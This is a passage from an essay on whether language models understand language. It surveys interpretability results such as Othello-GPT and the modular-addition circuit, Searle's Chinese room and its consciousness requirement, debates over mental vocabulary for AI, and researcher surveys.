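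In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that several open language models add and multiply using many neurons that each follow a simple rule, rather than a general method. For example, a neuron might become active when the answer lies between 150 and 180 and make the numbers in that range more likely. No single rule gave the answer, but together the rules explained most of the models' accuracy. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics". It is neither a lookup table of sums nor the method taught in school, and it fits what Anthropic later found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

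Most of these studies, like the favourable studies of Othello, used small networks trained on one kind of data, so they don't show how coherent the internal models of the strongest systems of late 2026 are. But the unfavourable results show that accurate predictions don't guarantee an accurate internal model, even if a probe can read the right facts from the vectors.

### Understanding by degrees of connection

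Beckmann and Queloz try to account for both kinds of result. They start with the idea that to understand something is to grasp how its parts are connected, and distinguish three ways a language model might do so:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects different appearances of the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the prompt named it, described it in another language or showed a picture of it. When they forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model said that it was the bridge.
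- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects things to the facts about them, and in some cases keeps track of changes. Othello-GPT is the main example.
- *Principled understanding* connects many facts through a rule that produces them.

For the last kind, their best example is a one-layer Transformer that Neel Nanda and others trained to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 positions, where 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. At first it only memorized the sums in its training data. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it also began to answer sums it had never encountered, and the researchers were able to work out how. It had learned to treat each number as an angle *θ* on a circle and to add angles with a formula from trigonometry:

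$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b)=\cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b-\sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

It then gave each possible answer *c* a score of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), where *k* is the number of times the circle turns as the numbers run from 0 to 113. The score is highest for the right answer, but with a single value of *k* some wrong answers come very close. The network therefore added the scores from five values of *k*. Two are enough to show why this helps:

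| Answer to 55 + 71 | Score for *k* = 1 | Score for *k* = 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (right) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

Beckmann and Queloz say this circuit satisfies the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding. It relies on true geometric facts, replaces a long list of sums with one principle, and works for new cases. But a pocket calculator's method works for new cases too, and Searle denied that adding machines understand anything. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the network found its principle by compressing examples, whereas an engineer gave the calculator its method. It isn't clear, though, why the origin of a method should affect whether the network or the calculator understands addition now.

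Beckmann and Queloz caution that a language model usually handles a task with a "motley mix" of mechanisms, which work in parallel without much central control. Some are general, and others are shortcuts or memorized text. For example, researchers have found a circuit that checks whether an argument is logically valid, but other mechanisms can overwhelm it if the conclusion sounds absurd. Othello-GPT also contains "clock neurons", which track how far the game has gone and favour moves that are common at that stage.

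Because a language model can mix memorization with reasoning, a simple yes or no answer about whether it understands is misleading. In one study that Beckmann and Queloz describe, Jack Merullo and colleagues removed the parts of a model's weights that mattered only for a few specific inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it largely kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a passage it was given. The same model could therefore recite one answer and work out another, and a reader might not be able to tell which it had done.

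People use shortcuts and memorized answers too, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can also override a shortcut and look for a simpler principle that explains more. They think this ability is a large part of why we trust someone who understands a subject. They consider language models weak at finding new principles after training, and cite the ARC puzzles, in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. That example is now dated, because according to the ARC Prize Foundation's July 2026 page *Claude Opus 5*, that model scored 97.5 per cent on the first version of the test. But the score doesn't show how the model solves the puzzles, and Beckmann and Queloz warned that success alone isn't enough to establish whether a model has found a principle or is using many shortcuts.

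### What the findings mean for each objection

The surface-statistics hypothesis, that patterns of co-occurring words explain everything a model does, is false. Othello-GPT disproves the general claim that models trained to predict sequences can learn only such patterns, since it uses an internal representation of a board that appears nowhere in its data. The Dallas experiment provides similar evidence from a commercial language model. The hypothesis could be saved by counting the board as a very complicated statistical pattern in lists of moves, but then it would no longer predict that a model will fail at anything. It is still plausible that models often rely on surface patterns and that good answers can hide this. The taxi maps and the bags of heuristics support this narrower claim.

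Bender and Koller's argument is less vulnerable, because Othello-GPT is in much the same position as their octopus. Nothing in its training data indicates that the discs are black and white rather than red and blue, or that there are any discs. Suppose someone replaced the names of the squares with arbitrary numbers and gave the lists of moves to an expert who knew that they recorded random games of Othello. She could probably work out which squares were neighbours. But rotating the board 180 degrees, or reflecting it in either long diagonal, leaves the rules and the starting position unchanged, so at least four ways of putting the numbers on a real board would fit the games equally well, however many games she had. Something else, such as the history of the tokens or a function the network acquired in training, has to connect a network's internal board to an actual one.

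The findings count against Bender and Koller's claims about what a text-only system cannot do. They expected the octopus to fail in new situations, but Othello-GPT chose legal moves even for positions that no game could reach. The taxi models, however, failed when a journey left the usual routes. Whether a text-only system can handle new situations seems to depend on what it has learned, not on a limit shared by all such systems.

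Searle can call all of these representations more syntax. The man in the room could do Othello-GPT's calculations by hand, and could even intervene by adding the right numbers at the right step, without discovering that the numbers had anything to do with a game. The researchers could label a vector "mine" only because they already knew the rules of Othello. No probe or intervention could answer this objection, because each shows how some numbers depend on others, and Searle denies that any such relation is enough for meaning.

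The interventions do bear on Searle's later argument, that a computer runs a program only because someone interprets it that way. Putnam's rock matched a program only in what it actually did. Researchers changed one internal state in Othello-GPT and correctly predicted how the output would change in thousands of positions, including some that no legal game could reach. The network would depend on that state in the same way even if nobody had ever interpreted it. Searle could accept this and still say that a real causal pattern is not meaning. But then he couldn't cite the taxi model's bad map in his favour, because he would deny understanding even to a model with a perfect map.

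## Whether understanding requires consciousness, and what the word means

If no causal pattern inside a machine is enough for meaning, Searle has to say what people have that the pattern lacks. In 1980 he said only that he knew what the English sentences meant and had no idea what the Chinese ones meant. He later tied that knowledge to consciousness.

### From understanding to consciousness

Searle's 1980 paper is about understanding stories, but its abstract already concludes that running a program is never sufficient for intentionality. Searle added consciousness later, naming it alongside intentionality in the 2010 restatement that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes.

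Searle connected understanding to consciousness by distinguishing original from derived intentionality. A printed menu is about hamburgers only because people read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A diner's thought about a hamburger has original intentionality because it doesn't depend on a reader. Searle held that a state can have original intentionality only if it is conscious or could become conscious.

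Searle had to account for beliefs that people aren't conscious of, such as the belief of a woman in dreamless sleep that Paris is in France. In his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he began with the fact that a thought presents its object in a particular way. Someone who knows no chemistry can want water without wanting H<sub>2</sub>O, although they are the same thing. Searle argued that facts about neurons and behaviour can't determine which of these a person wants, whereas a conscious desire does. The sleeping woman has no conscious thoughts, only neurons, so he concluded that her belief is about Paris because those neurons could produce a conscious thought about Paris. He also concluded that rules nobody could become aware of, including some that linguists have proposed for grammar, are not mental.

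On this view, a computer that could never be conscious has no thoughts about anything, however well its internal states track a story. This relies on the doubtful claim that only consciousness can settle what a thought is about. A man who wants water but has never heard of H<sub>2</sub>O will turn down a glass offered to him as "H<sub>2</sub>O", so his behaviour distinguishes a desire for water from a desire for H<sub>2</sub>O. Searle could ask what gives the man's words their meanings, but Coelho Mollo and Millière, for example, would answer with causes and a history of selection, without mentioning consciousness.

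The philosopher Terry Horgan agreed with Searle in 2013. He thought the real lesson of the Chinese room was that original intentionality requires inner states whose felt character is itself about something. On this view, part of what it is like to think that the hamburger is burned is that the thought is about a hamburger. The man in the room has experiences as he copies the Chinese symbols, but none of them is about hamburgers.

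Harnad also came to require feeling. He had long argued that a system must be able to recognize and handle the things its words name. In 2012 he argued that even a robot with this ability could lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding. It might identify a burned hamburger and send it back to the kitchen without it feeling like anything to understand the order. The feeling of understanding is unreliable even in people, since a student can feel sure he has followed a proof and then be unable to reproduce it. Harnad could answer that he means any felt grasp of meaning, correct or not. But then a robot would need more than the feeling to understand correctly.

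If understanding requires consciousness, Searle has a better answer to one objection. Hauser accused him of inferring that he understood no Chinese from how obvious this seemed to him. Perhaps he understood it unconsciously. If understanding must at least be able to become conscious, his report that he doesn't understand is much better evidence. But the requirement also gives Searle's opponents a new way to disagree, since they can grant that a computer has no experiences and still say that it understands. Dennett thought Searle had confused the claim that syntax can't produce meaning with the claim that it can't produce *consciousness* of meaning.

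### Whether understanding and experience can come apart

The dispute is over whether there can be understanding without consciousness. Searle never said that consciousness is enough for understanding, and his story shows that it isn't, since the man in the room is conscious but understands no Chinese.

People say that a dog understands "walk" because it runs to the door, and that a toddler understands "juice" because she reaches for the cup. The Stanford Encyclopedia expresses doubt that such statements are about hidden experiences. It mentions Ludwig Wittgenstein's followers, who pointed out that we learn and teach language through what people say and do, since nobody can compare experiences directly. This is good evidence about how we decide whether to use the word "understands", but weaker evidence about what the word implies. Most people assume that dogs and toddlers have experiences,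 and they might stop saying that the dog understands if they learned it was clockwork.

The encyclopedia also describes a case in which a man is asked for the sum of 5 and 7 and answers "12", but consciously experiences hearing and understanding "What is the sum of 10 and 14?" All the processes that produced his answer were the right ones for 5 and 7. If experience determines what he understood, he misunderstood the question but still answered it correctly, and he would do the same with every other sum. It seems more natural to say that he understood the question and had an odd experience. Horgan could reply that experience and thought can't be separated so neatly, and nobody has ever found such a man.

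Daniel Tammet can recite thousands of digits of pi, and he reports experiencing colours that indicate the next digit. The encyclopedia suggests that unconscious processes in his brain probably produce both the digit and the colour. If so, the colours that seem to him to guide his recitation are a by-product of the processes that actually guide it. The feeling of understanding a sentence might also be a by-product, though one unusual skill is weak evidence about ordinary reading.

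### A difference that nobody could detect

Philosophers use "zombie" for an imaginary creature that looks and behaves just like a person but has no experiences. If understanding requires consciousness, a zombie that talks fluently about hamburgers understands nothing, and nobody could tell by talking to it. Natural selection also couldn't have favoured people who understood over zombies, since both behave the same way. Critics conclude that Searle's distinction between real and simulated understanding marks no real difference.

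Many philosophers would reject the example. In the survey reported by Bourget and Chalmers (2023) in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, 24 per cent of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that zombies are metaphysically possible, 37 per cent that they are conceivable but not possible, and 16 per cent that they are inconceivable.

Searle thinks consciousness has effects, as when thirst makes someone drink. It could therefore have evolved because it was useful, even if a machine might get the same effects in another way. His argument doesn't need zombies that are physically identical to people, so the evolutionary objection works only against someone who thinks consciousness makes no difference to behaviour even in people.

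Detecting understanding is harder for Searle. He can point to a person's brain as evidence of understanding, but a computer has no brain, and he has ruled out its behaviour as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that if machines used language as well as people in every context, "real" understanding would be undetectable and irrelevant to what we use language for. Asking the machine doesn't help. ChatGPT's training text contains both opinions, and its answers to the entry's author in 2024 included both that it understood English words and that Searle's argument applied to it and it did not truly understand meaning.

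Consciousness that no one else can detect can still matter a great deal, as when an unresponsive patient is in pain. But whether to trust a machine's translation of a contract depends on whether the translation is accurate and whether the machine would still translate accurately if the wording changed. Undetectable consciousness would make no difference to either. People who say understanding requires it may have a good reason to care whether machines have experiences, but they haven't given a reason to distrust the machines' output.

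### What people mean by "understand"

In 1978 Schank wrote that his program understood a story if it could create "a linked causal chain of conceptualizations" representing what took place. For the hamburger story, the chain would run from the order to the burned hamburger, then to the man's anger, and then to his leaving without paying. A programmer could print out the chain and check it. By this definition the program understood some stories, and Searle had no reason to deny it.

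Searle objected because AI researchers claimed more than this. He cites Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1963 that computers had exactly the same kind of cognition as people. If researchers had meant only that a program understands a story as an automatic door "understands" its photoelectric cell, he said, the issue would not be worth discussing. Schank later used "understand" in a more demanding sense. By 2015 he held that no computer could understand what someone told it, and that IBM's question-answering system Watson "doesn't know what it is saying".

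In *How the Mind Works* (1997), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that Searle was merely exploring facts about the English word "understand". Pinker said that people are reluctant to use the word unless certain stereotypical conditions hold, and that nothing scientific depends on whether they use it. The room doesn't meet those conditions because it is slow and made of paper. Pinker cites a science-fiction story in which aliens can't believe that humans think, because human heads are full of meat.

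We can test Pinker's claim by forbidding the word "understand" and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. Searle and Schank agreed about what the program printed and how it worked, and neither needed to say that it had experiences. So much of their dispute was about whether to call this "understanding". But they could still disagree about whether the program's symbol for "hamburger" was about hamburgers or only meant something to the programmers. That disagreement doesn't depend on the word "understand", although "about" may need clarifying too.

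Simon returned to the subject with Stuart Eisenstadt in *A Chinese Room that Understands* (2002). They agreed that Searle had refuted the claim that *any* program that passes the Turing test must understand. But they argued that a computer can be programmed to meet the ordinary criteria for understanding, and that settling this required a definition that provides a test. They defined understanding a word as having an "intension" for it, which determines what the word applies to. A program has an intension for "hamburger" if it can pick out hamburgers from what its sensors detect. They examined three existing programs and concluded that computers do understand. They thought this was easier to establish for a machine than for a person, because we can see exactly how the machine works.

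A test of this kind is useful, but its result depends mostly on the definition of understanding chosen beforehand, and nobody can choose between definitions by running more tests. Searle could accept every result and say that the programs had passed a test of something other than understanding. A text-only language model would presumably fail because it has no sensors, but it might pass under Schank's definition.

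A definition can still be better or worse for scientific purposes. Block suggested that we may have to revise our concept of understanding to fit what we learn about machines, even if this conflicts with our intuitions. Chemists found that what people called jade was two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. "Understanding" may likewise turn out to cover several abilities that usually occur together in people but sometimes occur separately in machines, as Beckmann and Queloz's three kinds of understanding suggest.

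Searle had already replied "of course, of course" to critics who said that it is sometimes a matter for decision whether someone understands something. But he held that the computer, like his adding machine, was a clear case of something that understands nothing.

Searle is right that a vague word can have clear cases. But people disagree about whether a computer that converses like a native speaker is one of them, so he can't settle the argument by citing it as one. His comparison with an adding machine was more persuasive when computers could answer only a few questions about restaurants. Bender allows that models trained on both images and text have a very thin understanding, which is still more than zero.

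In 2023, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said that chatbots understand some of what they say in the way that people understand quantum mechanics, whose equations we can use to make predictions without deeply understanding why they are as they are. Searle could reply that a physicist at least knows that the equations are about electrons, which would make the physicist's understanding different in kind. But Hossenfelder's comparison fits the evidence that language models can often use a rule without being able to explain how they used it.

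### How to talk about the systems

People have to decide how to describe AI systems before philosophers agree on what "understanding" means. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) want writers to avoid mental verbs such as "think", "recognize" and "understand" for these systems. They also object to saying that someone "asked" a chatbot a question or that it "lied", and to "ignore", because only something that could pay attention can ignore anything.

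In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized terms like "understand" as "wishful mnemonics" when programmers use them to label parts of their programs. A programmer who names the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he ought to show. McDermott advised him to call it "G0034" and see whether he could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding.

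Bender and Inie argue that mental language oversells what a system can do and hides the people responsible for it. They recommend describing what people use a system to do, and what goes in and comes out. A writer can ask what a model is "good for" instead of what it is "good at". "Students use ChatGPT to summarize articles" is just as clear as "ChatGPT helps students", and it makes people the subject of the sentence.

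Their point about responsibility is a good reason to name the company, but it is no reason to deny that the systems understand. A company is responsible for the advice its employees give, even though the employees understand it. The worry about overselling depends more on what a system can do. Saying that GPT-4o "understands rhyme schemes" was misleading, because it could define a rhyme scheme and then fail to complete it. Avoiding the word can also mislead readers, if they conclude that a system can do only what a keyword program could.

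In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) suggests that claims about "reasoning" may come from a mismatch between the system, which models how words are distributed in text, and its testers, who interpret the result as reasoning. She also traces the readiness to compare brains with computers to a long series of borrowed metaphors, including Descartes's description of the nervous system in terms of hydraulic machinery and Herbert Spencer's comparison of the brain to a piano. In 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u", which Bender reads as an attempt to defuse her criticism by saying that people do the same thing.

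The history is a good reason not to take the computer metaphor for granted, but it doesn't show that the metaphor is wrong. The heart really is a pump, even though people had to build pumps before they could describe it that way. Whether "reasoning" describes what a model does also depends on what happens inside it. In the Dallas experiment, changing an intermediate step changed the answer, so the researchers were not reading that step into the output.

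Dennett was more permissive, holding that we can correctly describe something as believing or wanting if the description predicts its behaviour well. A chess player facing a computer does better by assuming that it wants to protect its queen than by studying its circuits. Dennett thought that the same was true of people, and that they had no further, original intentionality that Searle could say machines lacked. One can accept his advice about prediction without accepting his claim about original intentionality.

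This standard is less generous to language models than it may seem. If someone says that a model understands a concept, listeners will expect it to apply the concept wherever a person would. When it fails in cases that no person would find difficult, the description has led them to a wrong prediction, and Dennett has as much reason as Bender and Inie to want a better one. They would still disagree about how to describe an agent that finds another train when the first is cancelled. Saying that it "wants to get the user to the meeting" makes its next action easier to predict than listing its inputs and outputs does.

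Murray Shanahan takes a position between them. According to Fenoglio, he thinks that people attribute understanding, belief and intention to language models out of habits of speech rather than by warranted inference. But the idea of role play, which he presents with his co-authors, allows these words to describe the character a model plays. One can say that the character believes the train is cancelled without saying that the model believes anything. This works well for a chatbot with a persona, but it is less helpful when the output is a correct proof, because playing the part of a mathematician would not by itself make the proof correct.

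Fenoglio considers the question of whether language models understand secondary. He asks where meaning arises in a conversation with one, and locates it entirely in what people do with the output. But even if he is right that only people can be held responsible for a model's output, the model might still understand it, just as a child too young to sign a contract may be able to explain its terms.

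### How opinion divides

*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the complexity researcher David Krakauer, described two camps. One held that large language models understand language and can reason in a general way, though not yet as well as people. The other held that they can't understand, however fluent they are, because they have no experience or mental model of the world and have learned only the form of language. Mitchell and Krakauer thought there might be different modes of understanding, suited to different problems.

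*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) gives a rough idea of the camps' sizes. It reports a survey of 327 active researchers in language technology, about 5 per cent of those eligible, conducted a few months before the release of ChatGPT. Fifty-one per cent agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". The figure was 67 per cent for a model that also had other data, such as images, so some respondents apparently shared Bender and Koller's view that the problem was training on text alone. Respondents had to decide for themselves how much understanding counted as "non-trivial".

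Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers from several fields between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29 per cent considered current systems intelligent. About 56 per cent of students did, compared with about 23 per cent of senior researchers. But only 36 per cent of respondents said the systems lacked language understanding, while 63 per cent said they lacked consciousness.

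Højer and colleagues see a change since the even split of 2022, but that is hard to establish from these figures, because the earlier question was about what a text-only model could ever do, and the samples differed. An unmarked box also doesn't necessarily mean that the respondent thought the system had the ability. Forty-seven per cent did not mark embodiment as lacking, although ChatGPT has no body. Still, 63 per cent marked consciousness as lacking and 36 per cent marked understanding, so at least 27 per cent of respondents marked consciousness but not understanding, and didn't treat the two as the same thing.

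Philosophers were less divided about Searle's original case. SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), a blog post about Bourget and Chalmers's survey, reports that 67 per cent chose "doesn't understand" and 18 per cent "understands". It also reports that 33 per cent were functionalists about consciousness, so many functionalists probably didn't choose "understands". The question's wording may be part of the reason. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* gives it as "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?", which doesn't specify whether this means the man, the room or something the program creates. A supporter of the systems reply would say that the system understands but the man doesn't.
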